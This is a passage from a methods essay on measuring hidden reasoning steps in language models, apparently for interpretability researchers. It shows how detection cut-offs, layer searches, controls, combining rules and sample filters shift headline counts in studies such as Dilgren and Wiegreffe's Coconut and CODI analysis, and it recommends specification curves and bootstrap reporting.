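The right depth can even depend on the question. In another test, the model read a sentence that implied France without naming it. The model could still name the country after "France" was removed from the earlier layers in the range where the lens works. But when the model was asked to name a different country, the same edit made it about five times as likely to say "France" by mistake. The first question alone would have suggested that the model didn't use "France" in those earlier layers.

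Outside Anthropic, *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) applied the J-lens to Minerva-7B. At every depth, the J-lens found more of the tokens the model was suppressing than the logit lens did, but the paper concludes that the J-lens is more useful for reading than for intervening, and describes its own automatic causal verdict as unreliable. The causal test used only 25 prompts, 18 of which had the same kind of framing, so it is weak evidence against the stronger results on Claude. It does suggest that a swap that works on one model should be tested again on another.

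### Choosing the strength and the layers

Trying other strengths and layers after an edit fails inflates a strict count, just as searching every site inflates a broad one, because each extra setting gives an edit another chance to succeed by accident. Suppose an edit to an unused value produces the predicted answer by accident 3% of the time. Five strengths and six ranges of layers give 30 settings. If these were independent, at least one would succeed about 60% of the time (1 − 0.97³⁰). Real settings are correlated, so the true figure would be lower.

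Accidental matches are more likely when there are few plausible answers. Most questions of this kind involve animals with 2, 4, 6 or 8 legs, so a disrupted model could easily guess 6. Swapping in several animals helps, because a model that is only guessing won't say 6 for the ant, 4 for the dog and 2 for the robin.

The remedies are the same as for choosing sites. A researcher can pick one strength and one range of layers on separate prompts, then keep them for the test. Or, for each real edit, the researcher can run the same search over strengths and ranges with a control edit of the same size. For example, we could replace "spider" with "table" at every strength and range, and record how often any of them changes the answer to 6.

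Gurnee and colleagues did something similar when they planted concepts in the model's state and asked it whether it noticed anything. They compared the J-space part of a concept with the remainder, using the most effective strength for each. Choosing the best strength inflates both results, but the remainder still produced few reports, even at several times the strength, so this choice can't explain the difference.

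With such controls in place, the strict count works best as a lower bound. Suppose a readout finds 80 of 100 values, edits change the answer as predicted for 48 of them, and control edits almost never do. The model uses at least about 48 of the values. We can't tell whether it uses the other 32 or the 20 that the readout missed, which it could be using in the way it uses the length of a line.

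## How far do these choices together move a headline count?

Each of these choices can change a count, and a published figure depends on all of them. Some of the best evidence of their effect comes from Dilgren and Wiegreffe, who reported several counts for the same models and problems. For Coconut built on GPT-2 Small, they found a complete solution in 54% or 93% of correct answers, depending on two choices about what to accept.

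### The search for a complete solution

Coconut and CODI models take six latent steps before they answer. At each step, the last layer's hidden state becomes the next input, whereas an ordinary model would write a token and read it back. Both kinds of model learn from worked solutions. GSM8k-Aug is a set of school word problems, and the evaluation used the 1,194 of its 1,319 test problems whose reference solution ended in the correct answer. Alternative solutions from a second dataset brought the total to between one and ten valid solutions per problem, with a median of five.

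In one problem, Bailey starts with some money, receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100. To find out how much she started with, we calculate 5 × 8 = 40 and 100 − 40 = 60. The search works backwards:

1. Check that the answer, 60, is among the top ten tokens at the answer position.
2. Look for 100 and 40, the operands of the last step, among the top ten tokens at each latent position, from the last to the first.
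3. After finding 40, look for its own operands, 5 and 8, at earlier positions.
4. Count the solution as found only if every number has turned up.

The results depend heavily on which solutions are accepted and where the operands may come from:

| What the rule accepts | Coconut on GPT-2 Small | Other three models |
|---|---|---|
| The original solution, with all operands in the latent tokens | 54% | At most 17% |
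| Any known solution, with all operands in the latent tokens | 65% | 8% to 17% |
| Any known solution, with operands from the question allowed | 93% | 65% to 71% |

The abstract reports the bottom row as a range, 65% to 93%. That row best fits the usual definition of an intermediate value, because it doesn't require the model to copy numbers from the prompt. But it's much less demanding than "a complete solution" suggests. If the model answers Bailey's problem correctly, the 60 passes automatically, and the question supplies 5, 8 and 100, so the search only has to find 40. A one-step problem has no intermediate value, so any correct answer would count as a complete solution under this rule.

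Sampling error is small by comparison. Coconut on GPT-2 Small answered 401 of the 1,194 problems correctly, so the 95% margin of error is about 5 points for the 54% figure and 2.5 points for the 93% figure.

How the 39-point difference splits between the two choices depends on which one we relax first. Allowing alternative solutions first, as in the table, adds 11 points, and then allowing operands from the question adds 28. If we allowed operands from the question first, the middle figure would be the rate for the original solution with those operands allowed. If that rate were 90%, allowing alternative solutions would then add only 3 points.

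#### Why the search fails on some correct answers

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also examined correct answers in which the search had failed. They identified three main reasons, each with an example from Coconut on GPT-2 Small:

- *The list of solutions was incomplete.* In a problem about crabs, the reference solution adds 36 and 40 to get 76, then adds 46. The model apparently added all three numbers at once, so the 76 never appeared.
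- *The model wrote a number differently.* The reference solution represents 30% as 30/100, but the latent tokens contained only 30.
- *One value was missing.* In a problem about recycling, the search found 6 and 15 but not their sum, 21, although 210 and 2100 were on the list. The whole solution therefore counted as missing, even though two of its three intermediate values were present.

They conclude that their counts are a lower bound on how interpretable the models are. That's reasonable for these failures, but a count is a lower bound only if false matches are rarer than misses, which depends on the controls.

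### What the controls rule out

In the earlier random-solution control, at least one of five solutions from other problems turned up in only 2% to 8% of cases, even when operands from the question were allowed. If the five are independent, a single random solution would turn up in about 0.4% to 1.7% of cases.

However, the test is much harder for a random solution than for the real one. The random solution's operands come from another problem, so they will rarely be in this question, and the allowance that helps the real solution so much hardly helps the random one. If a wrong number has a 30% chance of appearing, as in the earlier example, a false value in place of Bailey's 40 passes 30% of the time. A random two-step solution such as 12 × 3 = 36, 36 + 9 = 45 needs 12, 3, 36 and 9 all to appear, so it passes at most 0.8% of the time (0.3 to the fourth power).

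The low control rate therefore doesn't measure how often a single intermediate value passes by chance. A closer control would keep the question's numbers and replace only the 40, for example with 30 or with 5 + 8 = 13.

Wrong answers are another point of comparison, because they involve the same kind of problem and the same search. When the search could use operands from the question, it found a complete correct solution for 24% to 36% of wrong answers, compared with 65% to 93% of right ones. The difference suggests that the latent tokens reflect something about whether the model will succeed.

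But the comparison exaggerates the difference. The search requires the correct answer to be in the top ten at the answer position, which is always true of right answers but was true of only 46.5% to 56.0% of wrong ones. Among the wrong answers that passed this check, the search must have found the rest of the solution between 43% (24/56) and 77% (36/46.5) of the time. A large part of the gap may therefore come from this check.

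Finding a correct solution behind a wrong answer isn't necessarily a false match either. Coconut on GPT-2 Small answered Bailey's problem with 140. The number 40 ranked first at the second latent position, so the model had probably multiplied correctly and then added 40 to 100 instead of subtracting it. The correct answer, 60, ranked only sixth at the answer position, but that was enough for a top-10 rule to count the whole solution as found.

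Neither control shows that the model's answers depend on what the search finds. Dilgren and Wiegreffe replaced each latent token with its average over other problems, which removes information about the specific problem. Accuracy fell by 25 to 31.5 points in three of the models, but by only 5.8 points in Coconut on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. That model normally got 35.7% of problems right, and a version of Llama trained to answer immediately got 30.1%, so its latent tokens contribute little. Yet the search found a complete solution for at least 65% of the problems it got right.

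### Checking steps with altered prompts

Dilgren and Wiegreffe's other method doesn't need a reference solution. It checks each step by changing the step's operands in the prompt. To find candidate steps, it takes the top-ranked integer at a latent position as a result, then lists the steps that produce it from earlier results, integers at an earlier position and numbers in the question.

In one problem, Ali has won 22 medals, his friend has won 5 fewer, and together they have a tenth of all the medals awarded. A latent token had 17 as its top integer, and 22 − 5 was one of the candidate steps. Changing the 5 to 6 turned the 17 into 16, as predicted, and so did changing the 22 to 21. The step passed all three of its checks. But the model gave 400 and 367 as its answers to the two altered problems, where the correct answers were 380 and 370. The checks confirm only that this one step responds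 to the prompt as subtraction would.

As noted earlier, the share of correct answers with a fully verified solution for Coconut on GPT-2 Small fell from 93% to 84% to 67% as the number of checks each step had to pass rose from one to three. Here is what those requirements would do if a real step passed each check 90% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time, independently. Both rates are invented:

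| Checks a step must pass | Real step passes | Three real steps all pass | Wrong step passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 99.9% | 99.7% | 27% |
| Two of three | 97% | 92% | 2.8% |
| Three of three | 73% | 39% | 0.1% |

The loosest version makes false matches more likely, especially because the search tries other candidate steps until one passes. With five independent wrong candidates, at least one would pass 79% of the time. The strictest version rejects many real solutions, because a single error on an altered prompt fails the step. So the loosest version's 93% may be too high, and the strictest version's 67% too low.

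Both methods gave 93% for this model by coincidence, so neither result confirms the other. The altered prompts need numbers that are all different and each fit in a single token, which left only 460 problems. The altered-prompt method also tests different things, since it accepts solutions that aren't on any list but requires each step to respond to changes.

Coconut on GPT-2 Small had verified solutions up to 62 points less often when its answer was wrong than when it was right. Replacing GPT-2 with Llama lowered the Coconut figures by up to 49 points but changed the CODI figures by at most 8 points.

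### From steps to whole solutions

Suppose a solution has five steps and a rule finds each one 80% of the time, independently. The headline count then depends on how the study combines the steps:

| Headline count | Result |
|---|---|
| Average share of steps found | 80% |
| Solutions with at least one step found | 99.97% |
| Solutions with at least four steps found | 74% |
| Solutions with all five steps found | 33% |

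In practice, steps aren't independent. If the rule finds every step in 80% of problems and none in the rest, the average is still 80%, and so is the share of complete solutions. If the rule instead misses exactly one step in every problem, the average is again 80%, but no solution is complete. Reporting both figures shows whether the misses are concentrated in a few problems or spread over many.

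Requiring a whole solution also makes the count depend on how long the problems are. With operands from the question allowed, Dilgren and Wiegreffe's rate on GPT-2 Small fell from 99% for two-step solutions to 38% for five-step ones with Coconut, and from 85% to 20% with CODI. Coconut would score 93% on a test set with nine two-step problems for every five-step one, but 69% on a set with equal numbers of each.

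The combining rule accounts for only part of this decline. A two-step solution has one intermediate value and a five-step solution has four. If each value were as easy to find in long problems as in short ones, and misses were independent, we'd expect complete five-step solutions 96% of the time for Coconut (0.99 to the fourth power) and 52% for CODI (0.85 to the fourth power). Even if no solution had more than one miss, the rates would be 96% and 40%. The actual rates are much lower, so individual values must also be harder to find in longer problems.

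Dilgren and Wiegreffe attribute the decline to the models' limited capacity for long solutions. This Coconut model's training fits that explanation. It replaced written steps with two latent tokens each, up to six in total, which leaves room for three steps, and the rates generally began to fall when solutions had more than three.

### Counting only correct answers

Most of these figures cover only problems that the model answered correctly. This makes sense if the question is how a model reaches its right answers, but readers can easily take "93%" to mean 93% of problems. For Coconut on GPT-2 Small, 93% of 401 correct answers is about 373. The other denominators give quite different results:

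| Question | Share |
|---|---|
| How many correct answers have a complete solution? | 93% |
| How many problems have both a correct answer and a complete solution? | 31% |
| How many problems have a complete solution, whatever the answer? | 47% to 55% |

The last row is a range because it combines the 373 with 24% to 36% of the 793 wrong answers.

Scoring only the problems a model answers correctly can also make a better model look worse. Suppose a weak model solves 400 easy problems, and a rule finds complete solutions in 90% of them. A stronger model does equally well on those 400 and solves another 300 harder problems, where the rule finds complete solutions in 50%. The rule finds 510 complete solutions for the stronger model and 360 for the weak one, but the stronger model's headline count is 73%, compared with 90% for the weak one.

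A similar effect could influence the comparison between Dilgren and Wiegreffe's models, since CODI on Llama answered 683 problems correctly and Coconut on GPT-2 Small answered 401. To compare models fairly, a researcher can use only the problems that both models solve, or report the rate separately for each solution length.

### Specification curves

Psychologists and other researchers have a similar problem when they process data for statistical analysis. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, point out that one set of raw data yields many processed data sets, depending on what the researchers exclude and how they code the rest, and that each can give a different result. They propose a *multiverse analysis*, which means running the analysis on all the data sets that reasonable choices would produce. Short and colleagues (2026),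 in *MultiCurious*, note that these choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical basis, which is also true of choosing the top ten tokens over the top five.

A *specification curve* is a closely related method. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020), in *Specification curve analysis*, describe three steps:

1. List the specifications (complete sets of analysis choices) that are theoretically justified, statistically valid and not redundant.
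2. Plot all the results so that readers can see which choices matter.
3. Test the results jointly.

Simonsohn and colleagues applied specification curve analysis to three published findings about the effects of names in job discrimination and hurricanes. One finding was robust, one was weak and one was not robust at all. According to FORRT's *Specification Curve Analysis*, the method has been distinguished from multiverse analysis by its style of graph and its use of inferential statistics.

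A specification for a step count is a detection rule together with a way of combining steps and choosing problems. Published figures already show how much some of these choices matter. In each row below, the model and the problems stay the same:

| Choice | Study and model | Stricter | Looser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept alternative solutions | Dilgren and Wiegreffe, Coconut on GPT-2 Small | 54% | 65% |
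| Allow operands from the question | Dilgren and Wiegreffe, Coconut on GPT-2 Small | 65% | 93% |
| Require three checks per step or one | Dilgren and Wiegreffe, Coconut on GPT-2 Small | 67% | 93% |
| Top 2 or top 10, average over three values | Brauer and colleagues, DeepSeek V3 on equations | 51% | 85% |
| Add a judge model | Brauer and colleagues, DeepSeek V3 on two atomic numbers | 35% | 82% |
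| Grade a verbalizer's texts as Strict or at least Ambiguous | Forum post on verbalizers, Gemma 3 27B | 16% | 76% |

The differences range from 11 to 60 points. We can't add them up, because they come from different studies and each row changes only one choice. Measuring how the choices interact would require running all the combinations on the same hidden states.

#### An invented curve for the running sum

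Suppose a researcher tests many sums like (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, each with two intermediate values. The researcher considers two cut-offs (first place or top ten), two searches (one fixed layer or any layer) and two headline counts (the average share of values found, or the share of sums with both). That makes eight specifications. All the numbers here are invented, and the misses are independent. The control column gives the result for matched wrong numbers under the same rule:

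| Cut-off | Layers | Headline count | Correct values | Controls | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First place | Fixed | Both values | 16% | 0% | 16 |
| First place | Fixed | Average | 40% | 1% | 39 |
| Top ten | Fixed | Both values | 42% | 1% | 41 |
| First place | Any | Both values | 49% | 1% | 48 |
| Top ten | Fixed | Average | 65% | 12% | 53 |
| First place | Any | Average | 70% | 10% | 60 |
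| Top ten | Any | Both values | 88% | 49% | 39 |
| Top ten | Any | Average | 94% | 70% | 24 |

The count ranges from 16% to 94% for the same model and hidden states. Searching any layer instead of a fixed one adds about 35 points on average, accepting the top ten instead of only first place adds 29, and averaging over values adds 19. The effects interact, so averaging adds 24 points under the strictest search but only 6 under the loosest, where nearly every value already passes.

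The rule that gives the highest count, 94%, also passes 70% of wrong numbers. A researcher who reported only that count would be choosing the specification with the second-smallest gap between the two rates. The results in the middle of the table are stronger evidence that the model holds these values.

For the joint test, the researcher could shuffle the solutions among the problems, recalculate all eight counts and record their median. Repeating this 1,000 times would show how high the median gets by chance. Testing each specification separately wouldn't provide eight independent confirmations, because they all use the same problems and hidden states.

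Some choices shouldn't go into the same curve. *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) discusses the pitfalls and promise of these methods and offers a framework for evaluating the choices. For step counts, the main danger is mixing specifications that answer different questions. One might test whether a probe can recover 21 and another whether editing 21 changes the answer, so an average of the two rates would mean very little. A rule that everyone knows is bad, such as an any-site search with no controls, also shouldn't be included just to make the range look wider.

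### A threshold sweep in a study of facts

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, show how a study can report its sensitivity to a cut-off. They tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to find out whether factual errors come from missing knowledge or failed recall. They define "encodes" by the model's answers, without reading hidden states, so the word means something different in their study than it does for hidden steps.

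A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tasks: completing the original sentence after the Wikipedia text that precedes it, or answering a question after the same text. The model answers each task eight times, and its grade is

g = correct / (correct + incorrect)

A fact counts as encoded if g is above a threshold τ, set at 0.5. By this definition, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts.

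They then repeated the analysis with five other thresholds, up to 0.99, where every gradable answer has to be correct. The exact shares changed, but the main conclusions held. The strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts, recall failures caused many of the errors, and letting the models reason first recovered more than 10% of facts. This is a good way to present a sweep because it shows which findings depend on the threshold τ.

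Sweeping one threshold doesn't test the effect of the other choices, though. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks, but as *known* only if it answers all four of another set of questions correctly. If a model had an independent 78% chance of passing each task or question, it would encode 95% of facts but know only 37%. GPT-5 encoded 95.3% and, without reasoning first, knew 61.8%. The rules for combining results could explain some of that gap. Calderon and colleagues chose different rules deliberately, reasoning that one success is enough to show storage, while robust knowledge shouldn't depend on a question's wording.

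They also compared three ways of handling answers that were only partly correct or impossible to grade. For Gemini-3-Pro, the encoded share was between 98.1% and 98.3% whichever they used. They describe the differences as negligible, but for the smallest model, Gemma3-1B, the share ranged from 14.3% to 21.6%. The choice can matter much more for a weaker model than for one near 100%, so a sensitivity check on one model doesn't show how sensitive the others are.

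Calderon and colleagues compared questions asked in the two directions (from subject to object and the reverse) using only encoded facts. Because this conditioning might have favoured one direction, they repeated the comparison on all facts and separately for each type of answer, and got the same pattern.

### What to report

A reader needs enough information to work out what a count would have been under another reasonable rule. Here is a reporting list, with invented entries for a study of the running sum:

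| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Full detection rule | J-lens at "=", first place among all tokens, exact number only |
| Number of sites searched | 12 layers per value, chosen on separate sums |
| Control rate under the same rule | 4% of matched wrong numbers pass |
| Counts at several cut-offs | Top 1: 61% (controls 4%). Top 3: 72% (11%). Top 10: 85% (38%) |
| Exact and partial credit, separately | Exact value: 61%. Last digit, by probe: 74% (baseline 12%). Number of digits, by probe: 93% (baseline 88%) |
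| Combining rule | Average over values: 61%. Both values: 43%. At least one: 79% |
| Sample filters | 260 sums written, 230 with single-token values, 200 of those answered correctly |
| Uncertainty over problems | 95% interval for the 61%: 56% to 66% |

A study should report the number of sites searched alongside the control rate, since each additional site raises the chance of a false match. It must also apply the same filters to the controls as to the correct values. If it drops problems with wrong answers, it should still give the rate for those problems (here there are 30), so readers can see whether the count is related to success.

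Uncertainty should be calculated over problems because steps from the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose a study finds 80% of the steps in 200 five-step problems. Treating the 1,000 steps as independent gives a 95% margin of 2.5 points. If any two steps in a problem have a correlation ρ, the variance is larger by a factor of

1 + (5 − 1) × ρ

With ρ = 0.5, the factor is 3 and the margin grows to 4.3 points. If the steps in each problem always succeed or fail together, the margin is 5.5 points, the same as for 200 single steps.

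A *bootstrap* over problems accounts for this without an estimate of ρ. The researcher draws 200 problems at random from the original 200, allowing repeats and keeping each problem's steps together, and recalculates the count. The researcher repeats this 1,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Recalculating the control rate on the same draws also gives an interval for the gap.

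Calderon and colleagues used a bootstrap that resampled the eight answers to each question, and found that their shares were stable to within half a point. That covers the randomness of the model's answers, but not the choice of facts. With 2,150 facts, a share near 50% would have a margin of error of about 2 points from the choice of facts alone.
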